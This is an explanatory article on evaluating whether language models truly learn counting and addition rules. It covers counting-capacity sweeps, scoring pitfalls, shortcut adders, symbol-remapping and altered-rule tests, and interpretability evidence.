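According to Hou et al. (2025), exact counting requires pairing each item with one number word, using the words in a fixed order, and taking the last one as the total. People also have a "number sense", which gives a quick estimate without these steps. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) describes how children learn to count from 1 to 5 and then generalise to all the whole numbers, which is a good example of rule mastery.

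Dai and Fan, in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), tested 126 language model variants for the same ability, without giving them tools. In each prompt, they showed the model a row such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter occurred. They told it to return only a single integer.

The design meets most of the requirements for a good sweep. Every row has one correct answer, a program can check it, and only the length changes. But for a given letter and separator, there is only one problem at each length. To compare different problems of equal size, the tester has to change the symbols.

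### Climbing the ladder

Dai and Fan searched for each model's limit with an adaptive procedure:

1. Start with a centre, L, of 32 items.
2. Draw 16 lengths at random within 20% of L, and ask the model to count a row of each length.
3. Divide the average size of the 16 errors by L.
4. If the result is below 5%, call this tier stable and move up to 64, 128, 256 and so on.
5. After a failed tier, search between the highest stable centre and the lowest failed one, halving the gap each time.

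The highest stable centre is the model's *stable counting capacity*. A model that fails the first tier gets a score of "below 32".

Because the lengths are random, a model is very unlikely to pass with one fixed guess. Dai and Fan calculate in a supplement, *The Limits of Exact State Tracking in Language Models*, that the best fixed guess would be off by about 10% on average and would pass a tier about 0.025% of the time.

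A model can still meet the threshold with many wrong counts. Suppose a model rounds every count to the nearest ten. The table shows invented results for the tier centred on 64.

| True count | Answer | Error | True count | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 50 | 2 | 64 | 60 | 4 |
| 53 | 50 | 3 | 66 | 70 | 4 |
| 55 | 60 | 5 | 68 | 70 | 2 |
| 57 | 60 | 3 | 69 | 70 | 1 |
| 58 | 60 | 2 | 71 | 70 | 1 |
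| 60 | 60 | 0 | 73 | 70 | 3 |
| 61 | 60 | 1 | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| 63 | 60 | 3 | 76 | 80 | 4 |

The errors add up to 42, so the average is 2.6, or 4.1% of 64. The model passes with one correct answer out of 16. A model that was always one short would pass every tier without ever being right. A model with a good number sense would also pass every tier if its estimates were off by 2% or 3% on average.

The threshold can also be too strict. A model passes this tier only if its errors add up to 51 or less, so one answer of 500 makes it fail even if its other 15 answers are exactly right.

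### What exact scoring changed

In a later revision, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026), Dai and Fan dropped the tolerance and counted only exact answers as correct. They tested every length in turn, starting from 1. The *counting capacity* is now the length that best separates the shorter rows, which the model mostly counts correctly, from the longer rows, which it mostly miscounts. The first wrong answer doesn't set the capacity, because nearly every model made an isolated mistake and then counted longer rows correctly.

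The table compares the two methods. Where the last column has two figures, the first is without reasoning and the second with it.

| Model | Ladder with 5% tolerance | Exact answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2,176 | 580, 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,536 | 580, 620 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 896 | 364, 364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 768 | 618, 622 |
| GPT-5.4 | 608 | 208, 174 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 352 | 518 |
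| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 176 | 132, 131 |
| GPT-5 | 112 | 101 |

Claude Opus 4 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on the ladder, but the two are almost level when only exact answers count. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved up, perhaps because a few answers that were far off had made it fail on the ladder. The two versions of the test also had different output limits, so scoring may not explain every change.

Some of the lowest scores in the May study are doubtful for another reason. Thirty entries failed the first tier, including Mistral Small 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. While preparing the revision, Dai and Fan found that the service hosting these two models returned an error whenever the instructions required a bare integer. Software can easily mistake such an error for an empty answer, so the two models may never have attempted the counting task.

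The revision covers 205 models. Every model whose limit it could determine lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the typical context window, the amount of text a model can take in, grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. Models also have a limit when counting dots in pictures. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at least 80% accurate up to about 150 dots, though the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is very uncertain.

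Repeated scans usually gave similar limits, but a single scan could differ from the others by 20 to 30%, which was enough to create a false finding. In one scan, Gemini 3.7 Flash's capacity seemed to drop to 64% of normal when it had to apply a rule to a row of digits while counting, but five new scans put it at 108%.

### How the models failed

In May, Dai and Fan reported that models counted almost perfectly up to a limit and then failed abruptly. In the revision, they measured the drop with repeated scans. Accuracy fell from 80% to 20% over a median of one tenth of the model's limit, or about ten items for a model with a limit of 100.

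Independent errors would cause a much slower decline. If every item carried the same small chance of error and accuracy reached 50% at 100 items, it would fall to 80% at 32 items and 20% at 232. The version of the accumulated-noise formula tabulated earlier would still spread the fall over about 110 items. Counting is therefore one of the few tasks where the constant-error baseline clearly fails.

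The wrong answers in the May study clustered on round numbers. Models often answered 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away, and 500 was the most common answer. About 5% of all replies were something other than a single number. Some were blank, and others repeated the prompt or contained computer code. Dai and Fan concluded that the models had gone from counting exactly to guessing.

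Guessing does not explain some of the errors in the revision well. Beyond Gemini 3.7 Flash's limit, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was right in 49 of 56 replies, compared with about one in ten expected from guessing. In a separate scan with answers written in words, half of the errors beyond the limit were also exactly 100 too low, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, the model got it right in 233 of 240 cases, with up to 479 items. The model evidently kept part of the count but lost a hundred, possibly in the long written reasoning it produces before answering.

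How far a model could count also depended on the symbols. With commas between the letters, Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89, but with section signs (§) it reached only 19. The same change barely affected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbol and separator, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation, so the models' ranking stayed mostly the same.

Dai and Fan took this sensitivity as evidence against a single abstract counter that works for every symbol. It does show that surface details affect the result. But a counter has to separate the items before adding them up, and an unusual separator could disrupt the separation without affecting the addition.

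Capacity correlated only weakly to moderately with well-known benchmarks. The May supplement gives rank correlations of 0.37 with GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.36 with SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and 0.41 with ARC-AGI-2 (abstract grid puzzles). Dai and Fan concluded that such benchmarks largely fail to measure procedural reliability. The correlations could also mean that counting identical letters has little to do with these tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 has a capacity of at most 133, compared with about 620 for Opus 4.6, yet ARC-AGI-2 scores rose between those releases.

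Counting capacity correlated more strongly with METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Across 24 models, the correlation was still 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general capability. They found it by screening 66 benchmarks, but it held up after they corrected for that number. It is unclear whether capacity helps predict a new model's time horizon, because the estimated improvement in prediction could be zero or negative.

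### Does the demand for a bare integer cause the failure?

The instruction "Return only one integer" seems to forbid counting step by step in writing, which is the obvious method. If so, the test would measure how far a model can count without doing so.

For some models, this objection is at least partly right. In the May study, 11 models ignored the instruction and wrote out their counting in a total of 266 replies, and the grader accepted the last number they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the format in 143 of its roughly 160 replies. Its score of 512 therefore mostly measures written counting, while most other models answered immediately.

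In one experiment in the revision, Dai and Fan limited Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 128 tokens with reasoning off. It started counting in prose anyway, and the limit cut off 400 of its 460 replies. Its measured capacity was between 39 and 65, depending on the answer format, compared with 320 or more when it had 8,192 tokens. The lower figures mark the length at which it began writing out the count, so writing evidently let it count several times further.

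The objection doesn't explain the results of reasoning models, which can count in their reasoning before giving the integer. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning, but the median change in capacity was zero. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Some models ran out of tokens, but quadrupling their limit raised the median gain to only one item.

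This is surprising because GPT-5 reliably added more than 2,000 numbers in the running-sum experiment. Yet it miscounts identical letters once there are about 101, although adding one is easier than adding 57.

The revision suggests that the model fails because it loses its place in the row. Suppose it has written "40" in its reasoning and now needs the 41st letter. Every letter in the prompt looks the same, so nothing connects the "40" to a particular letter. A person would keep track by pointing at the letters or crossing them out, but the model can't mark its prompt.

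To test this, Dai and Fan gave three models tasks in which each step is easier to identify: following a chain of words that each point to another word, updating a running total, and tracking a simple machine through a series of states. Claude Sonnet 5, which had a counting capacity of 89, followed chains of about 300 links and updated a total 320 times without reaching its limit. So these models can carry out long procedures one step at a time.

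The written reasoning supports the same explanation. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong counts. In 247 of them, the model numbered items in its own copy or list, which no longer matched the prompt. One list ran to 1,000 before the model wrote that it still had to count the actual row.

Even a correct numbered list may not show that the model counted. The May supplement prints DeepSeek-R1-0528's reasoning on 96 letters. After much hesitation, the model numbered the letters from 1 to 96 and gave the right answer. But it had mentioned 96 before it began the list, so that number may have determined where the list ended.

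Both models also failed to copy long rows, a task that requires no counting. Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows exactly up to 448 letters and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420. Beyond that, Claude repeated material and Gemini left out whole blocks. The models therefore lose their place in long rows of identical symbols even when they don't have to count. This can't fully explain Claude's counting errors, because Claude loses count in rows a fifth as long as those it can copy.

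### Inside Gemma 3 27B

Gemma 3 27B is an open-weight model, so Dai and Fan could inspect its *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. In this experiment, the model made its first counting mistake at 27 symbols, and after that it gave answers such as 60 and 100 for sequences of many different lengths.

At each of the four layers they examined, they found a direction in the activations along which the values rise steadily with the count. The values tracked the count closely until the model failed, and then the pattern disappeared. The model's preference for the correct number over its competitors also shrank near the limit and sometimes reversed.

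A model may never use a signal that can be read from its activations, so Dai and Fan replaced the activations for a row of 10 letters with those from rows of 1 to 26 letters, stretched or compressed to fit. Replacing the activations at the letters in a middle layer moved the model's answer toward the other row's count. Replacing just those at the last position before the answer had an effect only in late layers. In this model, the count seems to build up across the letters and then move to the position where the model produces its answer.

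They were less successful at repairing failed counts. For rows of 27 to 160 letters, they pushed the signal to the value it should have had, but none of the 40 attempts produced the right answer. The model evidently uses more than this simple signal.

These results hold for Gemma 3 27B. In other models the signal didn't disappear, though the information became harder to use. For the revision, Dai and Fan examined six other models. Beyond the limit, the signal in the earliest layer they examined kept rising with the true count, but more slowly, while the signal in the last layer fell as the count rose. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra likewise found that they could still recover the count from two models when the models' answers were wrong.

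### Fingers or a rule?

In May, Dai and Fan concluded that models don't apply a learned counting rule. On their account, a model has a finite number of count-like states, "analogous to counting on fingers", and guesses once it has used them all.

A limit alone doesn't show whether a model has mastered the rule, because every physical counter has a limit. A car odometer with three wheels, like Miller and Chomsky's first device, has a complete rule but limited space. It adds one correctly until it reaches 999, then fails because it has no room for another digit.

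How low the limit is provides better evidence. An odometer uses place value, so one more wheel multiplies its range by ten. In binary, ten digits are enough to count past 1,000, and an eleventh doubles the range. A network with billions of parameters should easily be able to store ten binary digits. A limit near 50 would therefore suggest a system that needs a separate state for every number, rather than one that uses place value.

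But the newer evidence doesn't fit the finger-counting analogy well either. Bai and Mehrotra found that the activations for neighbouring large counts lay three to six times closer together than those for small counts. If the activations became too close together, the model could no longer distinguish 80 from 81, which would explain why small errors are so common in the revision.

There is also evidence that models do something like adding one. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms* that internal counters update from item to item and can be transferred to another context. In the revision, Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last few letters in a row with those from a row of another length, then added more letters. If the inserted activations stood for 20 and five letters followed, a model that continued from them would answer 25. The model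 gpt-oss-20b gave the predicted number in 10 of 13 cases, but two other models did so in fewer than half.

A counter that updates with each item should behave this way, but so would a chain of 50 fixed states within its range. The experiment therefore supports stepwise counting over a quick estimate of total length, but it doesn't show that the steps follow a rule that could continue indefinitely.

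Dai and Fan retreated from the stronger claim in their revision. They treat counting as a possible test of one ability, keeping a running summary that no single part of the text records, and say that its importance for longer tasks is still a hypothesis. The data better support this narrower claim. The sweep found a real and surprisingly low limit on counting identical symbols, but the models succeeded with labelled steps, so the limit is weak evidence that they can't follow rules.

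To help separate the explanations, the tester could put a different random word after each letter and let the model reason freely. The rule, the arithmetic and the correct total would stay the same, but the words would mark each letter's place. If the limit rose from 89 to several hundred, the main obstacle would have been keeping track of position. If it stayed at 89, the case that the model hasn't learned the rule would be much stronger.

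## What stable accuracy leaves unproved, and the tests that go further

Accuracy that stays flat as the problems grow doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule. It shows that the model's method gives right answers on the problems in the test, but methods other than the rule can do that too. Nor does a failure prove that the model lacks the rule, since a model that loses count at 89 letters may still know how to count.

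### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke published the best-known version of this problem in 1982. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic points out that all your past sums also fit a function that Kripke called *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If you had been following quus all along, you would have given the same answers, and the right answer now would be 5. Your reply of 125 rules out quus, but other functions differ from addition only at 1,000 or at a trillion. Any finite set of correct sums fits infinitely many such functions.

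In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models, with the training text in place of your past sums. They conclude that success on a finite test doesn't establish that a model has acquired the rule, even if the problems are unlike those in training. They propose testing two general abilities instead. One is abstraction, such as turning a word problem into a general formula and applying it to new numbers. The other is recursion, which means repeating a fixed step to increasing depth. These tests are useful but also finite, so Kripke's argument applies to them too.

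No test can satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but a tester can reasonably treat some rules as more plausible than others. Quus has an arbitrary threshold, and there is some evidence that models prefer simpler rules. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) gave GPT-4 examples that fitted both a simple rule (copy the first bit) and a more complex one (take the majority of three bits). GPT-4 followed the simple rule and used the complex one only when the examples ruled out the simple one.

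However, a rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. A network might find it easier to check a fixed number of digits for a carry than to follow a carry over any distance. That method would be wrong, but much more plausible than quus.

### An adder that looks back four digits

To see how well such a method could score, imagine an adder that checks only the four columns to the right when it decides whether a column receives a carry. It goes wrong only if a carry starts further away and passes through all four. With random digits, the chance of this is easy to estimate:

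1. A column starts a carry if its two digits add up to 10 or more, which has a probability of 0.45.
2. A column passes on a carry it receives, without starting one itself, if its digits add up to exactly 9. This has a probability of 0.1.
3. The chance that a given column starts a carry that passes through the next four is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045.
4. Such a chain can start in 16 columns of a 20-digit sum and in 96 columns of a 100-digit sum, so the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.07% and 0.43%.

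The adder scores about 99.9% at 20 digits and 99.6% at 100. Yet it gets 99999 + 1 wrong, answering 00000. The carry from the units column must pass through four columns to reach the sixth place, and the adder doesn't look that far back.

The table gives the accuracy of similar adders in percent. The first is the carry shortcut from the addition example.

| Columns checked | 20 digits | 100 digits |
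|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 92 | 64 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 95.7 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 99.6 |

With 200 random problems at each length, the four-column adder has an 87% chance of a perfect score at 20 digits and a 42% chance at 100. Its accuracy drops so little with length because long carry chains are rare even in long sums. The 64% in the second row is also the share of random 100-digit sums in which no carry passes through two columns in a row.

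Some real models have a similar weakness. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested small models on three-digit sums. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write the answer one digit at a time from the left, so they have to account for any carry into the first digit before writing the others. When the middle digits alone determined whether there was a carry, both models got the first digit right at least 99% of the time. When the middle digits added up to 9, so that the carry depended on the units, accuracy was 71% to 77% for Mistral and 81% to 86% for Gemma. Only about one random sum in ten is of this kind, and both models scored 93% or more overall.

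Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the models look one digit ahead and guess when that isn't enough. By their calculation, this method would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the models' actual scores. But that figure treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, and with random digits it falls to 95%. The models also beat the 50% expected from guessing on sums where looking one digit ahead isn't enough, so they probably had some information about the units. Their errors do occur where this method would produce them, which is stronger evidence for it than the match in overall accuracy.

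The same problem affects tests of concepts. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught models the meaning of an invented word, "bnik", through labelled examples. Suppose that bnik means "more than 5, but not 7". Tested on every whole number from 0 to 100, a model that has learned only "more than 5" will be wrong only about the number 7 and will score 99%. To avoid this, Wang et al. discarded concepts that differed from a simpler one on fewer than three inputs.

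They also tested equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, which helps expose a wrong concept. In this example, the only "no" cases are 0 to 5 and 7. The wrong concept fails on one of these seven, so it would score 93% on a balanced test.

### Other ways to get a flat curve

Training a model on problems from the same generator as the test can keep its accuracy stable as complexity rises. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way and also tested it on sums with letters in place of digits. The table shows accuracy in percent.

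| Digits | Ordinary sums, before | Ordinary sums, after | Letter sums, before | Letter sums, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 29.1 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 91.9 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7–9 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–12 | 79.0 | 96.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 13–16 | 71.3 | 96.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 18–20 | 56.4 | 86.8 | 0 | 0 |

After the training, the model's accuracy was nearly flat up to 16 digits but fell to zero on sums with letters, even short ones. This failure doesn't prove that the model had only learned patterns of digits, because narrow training can also make a model worse at following unfamiliar instructions. It does show that accuracy can hold up much better on longer sums without the model's skill becoming any more general.

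Accuracy can also look stable because the tested levels are too close together. In a separate breakdown by length, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 79% at every length from 9 to 13 digits, varying by less than half a point. Testing only those lengths would have made the model look extremely stable, although it scored 99% at three digits and 58% at 20. Scores of 100% at every level can hide a model's limit in the same way.

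Finally, raising the complexity parameter may not make the rule harder to apply. Extra digits in random sums add few long carry chains, so the four-column adder makes few extra errors. Adding more numbers makes carries much harder to predict. With two numbers, one of the 19 possible column sums leaves the carry dependent on the columns to the right, but with four numbers, 9 of the 37 do. In the experiment by Baeumel and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy fell from 96.5% with two three-digit numbers to 37.6% with four.

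*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that more complex problems were easier in some tasks where models had to infer a rule from examples. One plausible reason is that varied examples exclude more rival rules. If [2, 2] becomes [4, 4], the rule could be doubling, squaring or adding two. If [3, 7] becomes [6, 14], only doubling fits of these.

### Five follow-up tests

A tester who has found a flat curve can try to break it in several ways.

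| Test | What it adds | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Problems chosen to break a rival rule | Excludes a specific wrong method | The chosen problems may also need more working space |
| Consistency laws, such as A + B = B + A | Finds contradictions without an answer key | Random slips |
| Symbol remapping | Shows whether success depends on familiar symbols | Errors in translation |
| Altered rules | Shows whether the model follows the rule it receives | Interference from the usual rule |
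| Inspection of the network | Shows how the model reaches its answer | The method may change on larger problems |

### Problems chosen to break a rival rule

The most direct test is to give the model problems on which a suspected wrong method fails, because a few of these can reveal more than hundreds of random sums. The shortcut programs from the design stage can help find such problems, including rare ones that the main sweep missed.

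For addition, the tester can keep the length at 20 digits and raise the number of columns a carry must pass through from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A model that applies the full rule should stay accurate. The four-column adder's accuracy would fall to zero once a carry had to pass through four columns.

The problems should look ordinary. A model has probably seen 99999 + 1 many times and may remember the answer. In 47,382 + 52,618, the carry from the units also passes through four columns, but the model is much less likely to have seen this sum.

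A long carry chain is harder for a model that writes its answer from left to right without intermediate steps, because it must work out the whole chain before writing the first digit. A failure could then reflect the lack of intermediate steps. The tester can check this by letting the model write out the columns from right to left.

### Consistency laws

Correct answers must also agree with each other. Since A + B = B + A, a model that gives different answers for the two sums must be wrong on at least one. A tester can check answers against such laws without an answer key, which is useful when the correct answer is hard to compute.

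Yan and colleagues tested both orders of 50,000 sums and reported violations of commutativity in up to 20% of cases. Random slips could explain much of this. If a model gets each sum right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get exactly one of two attempts right in 32% of pairs, even when both attempts are the same sum in the same order. A fair test therefore checks whether the answers to A + B and B + A differ more often than the answers from two separate runs of A + B.

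Yan and colleagues came closer to this by running each sum ten times with some randomness. They first counted pairs where the model succeeded in one order and failed in the other in at least five runs, and found 3,232 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5,086 for Llama 3.3 70B. When they required the difference in all ten runs, the smaller model had only six such pairs, but the larger one still had 1,771. Slips can explain nearly all of the smaller model's violations, but the larger model's failures depended systematically on the order of the numbers.

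Passing the test proves little. The four-column adder always satisfies A + B = B + A because it treats both numbers alike. A better check for this adder is whether A + B = (A + 1) + (B − 1), since the adder gives 0 for 99999 + 1 but 100000 for 100000 + 0. Even this check reveals the error only if the tester includes a sum with a long carry chain.

Yan and colleagues also expect a model that uses one consistent method to stay equally accurate or become less accurate as numbers get longer. Many of the models they tested did worse on 4 to 6 digits, improved on 8 to 10, and then declined again. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the models using separate methods for different lengths, which Raju and Netrapalli also suspected in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

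The pattern is worth investigating, but it could have other causes. Some models split numbers into tokens of up to three digits, so certain lengths may be easier to align. The published figures for Qwen2.5-7B show a plateau rather than a clear dip and recovery.

### Symbol remapping

*Symbol remapping* replaces familiar symbols with arbitrary ones but keeps the rule the same. In one version of the test by Yan and colleagues, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stood for the digits 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 became dcce + dae. The prompt gave the sum of every pair of letters, explained how to carry, and included two worked examples.

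With ordinary digits, the 12 leading models in the paper's summary scored 73.8% to 99.8%. With letters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. The summary gives 7.5% as the highest score with letters, but the paper's tables show 9.6% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for DeepSeek-V3, and 56.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on. The drop is large for every model, though much smaller for the best reasoning model.

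These averages cover numbers of up to 20 digits, so they also reflect errors that accumulate across columns. A model that got one column in six wrong would solve only about 6% of 15-digit sums. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.6% with letters, but on numbers of one to three digits it scored 29% in one table and 55% in another.

The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their symbols. The prompt for ordinary sums asked the model to think step by step, while the letter version gave a long list of rules and asked for simple reasoning. When Yan and colleagues added rules and examples to ordinary sums, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at carrying, as judged by another model, fell by about 30 percentage points. Some of the drop with letters may therefore come from the longer prompt. Giving the same rules and examples with ordinary digits would show how much.

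Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, turn remapping into a score:

memory dependence = accuracy before remapping − accuracy after remapping

Yan and colleagues interpret a large drop in accuracy as a sign that a model relies on memorised symbols. But a weak model has less accuracy to lose. In their results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by 92 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 43, although Claude was much more accurate both before and after the drop, so the two accuracies are more informative than the difference between them.

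### The objection that remapping tests another skill

A model can fail a remapped sum because it can't handle the new symbols, even if it knows how to add. Someone who learned addition at school knows that 7 + 8 = 15 without thinking. If letters replaced the digits, they would have to look up every pair, and they would be slow and make mistakes even though they can add.

Small translation errors can greatly reduce accuracy. A sum of two ten-digit numbers involves about 30 symbols, counting the answer. If a model translates each symbol correctly 98% of the time and adds perfectly, it will get only about 55% of these sums right.

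To find out why accuracy drops on remapped sums, the tester can ask the model to translate letters into digits without adding, to add single pairs of letters, and to solve the same sum in ordinary digits. The tester can then multiply the accuracies for translating the numbers, adding them and translating the answer back. If the product is close to the accuracy on remapped sums, translation accounts for the drop. If remapped accuracy is much lower than the product, the model probably can't combine the steps, or its usual method of addition depends on digits.

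Some tests deliberately add another demand. *Semantic Deception* (2025) places addition problems in contexts with increasingly distracting meaning, to see whether models can ignore it. A failure on this test could come from distraction rather than an inability to add.

The objection limits what failing a remapping test can show, but passing one is still informative, because a model that adds well with arbitrary symbols can't be relying only on familiar strings of digits.

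### Altered rules

A harder test keeps the familiar symbols but changes what they mean. When Yan and colleagues used digits to stand for other digits, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on numbers of one to three digits was 1.3%, compared with 55% when letters stood for digits. The old meanings evidently interfered with the new ones.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, studied this interference with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench. They gave 11 models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final value of every variable. In one version, familiar symbols swapped meanings, so "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition. In another, rare letters from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the usual symbols.

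The researchers first checked that models could read the notation by asking them to match formal rules with English descriptions, and most were nearly perfect. They also tested the models on the ordinary programs without supplying any rules, and GPT-5-mini still solved 100% of the shortest set. Its 99% score with the rules therefore couldn't show whether it was using them, which only the altered versions could test.

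The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the best models under one of the two rule notations.

| Programs | Median steps | GPT-5-mini: usual | GPT-5-mini: swapped | GPT-5-mini: new symbols | Gemini 2.5 Pro: usual | Gemini 2.5 Pro: swapped | Gemini 2.5 Pro: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 20 | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated by a model | 180 | 96 | 76 | 86 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
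| Randomly generated | 190 | 51 | 14 | 23 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

When the symbols swapped meanings, Gemini lost only three points on the programs written by people but 43 on the randomly generated ones. The small loss on the first set therefore doesn't show that it follows whatever rules it receives. The extra steps in the random programs don't explain the larger loss, because the translated programs take almost as many and Gemini lost nine points on those. The random programs are also far longer, more deeply nested and unlike anything a person would write, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters.

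Notation also had a large effect. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B's score on the human-written programs was 71% under one formal notation and 7% under the other. A single altered-rule score could therefore depend as much on how the rule is presented as on the model's ability to follow it.

Failure on a swapped rule doesn't show that the model lacks the original one. A person who knows arithmetic well would also slip if "+" suddenly meant subtraction. To measure how much the old meanings interfere, the tester can compute each program's output under those meanings and check what share of the model's wrong answers match it. A high share would mean that the model had gone back to the old rule.

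Researchers have also disputed the results of altered tasks. Critics gave models letter puzzles based on a scrambled alphabet. In reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) presented evidence that models could solve these versions too.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers with access to a model's weights can also study how it computes an answer. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the digits of a sum from the activations of Mistral and Gemma just before the models wrote its first digit. The classifiers read the middle digit much more accurately than the last digit, for which their accuracy stayed below 24%. This fits the errors the models made when adding the units produced a carry.

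*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many separate neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. One neuron might make answers between 150 and 180 more likely, and another might do the same for answers that end in 3. Together they narrow the choice to 153, 163 and 173, and other neurons narrow it further. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) likewise found that a small model, Gemma-2-2b, had not learned a general algorithm for addition.

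In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama models used a shared set of arithmetic heuristic neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures.

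Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the state of these neurons, not from separate circuits for each format. But the successful attempt used the same numbers, so the copied activations may have contained the answer itself. The experiment also used only numbers up to 999, which these models read and write as single tokens, so it provides little evidence about how they carry digits in long sums.

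Networks can learn to represent carries. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the spaces to store the carry into the next digit. The paper suggests that large general models may show only heuristics because their training never required them to learn a systematic way to carry.

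Evidence between these extremes is harder to interpret. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that information about different parts of an addition problem became readable at different layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. This suggests that the model works in stages, but those stages could be part of an algorithm or a collection of heuristics. Also, as with the internal evidence on counting, a value may be readable from the network even if the model doesn't use it.

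Inspection can still give researchers a reason to expect correct answers at untested lengths, which a list of correct answers can't. They would have that reason if they found that a network used the same step for every column and passed each carry to the next. None of these studies shows such a step for long sums in a large general-purpose model.
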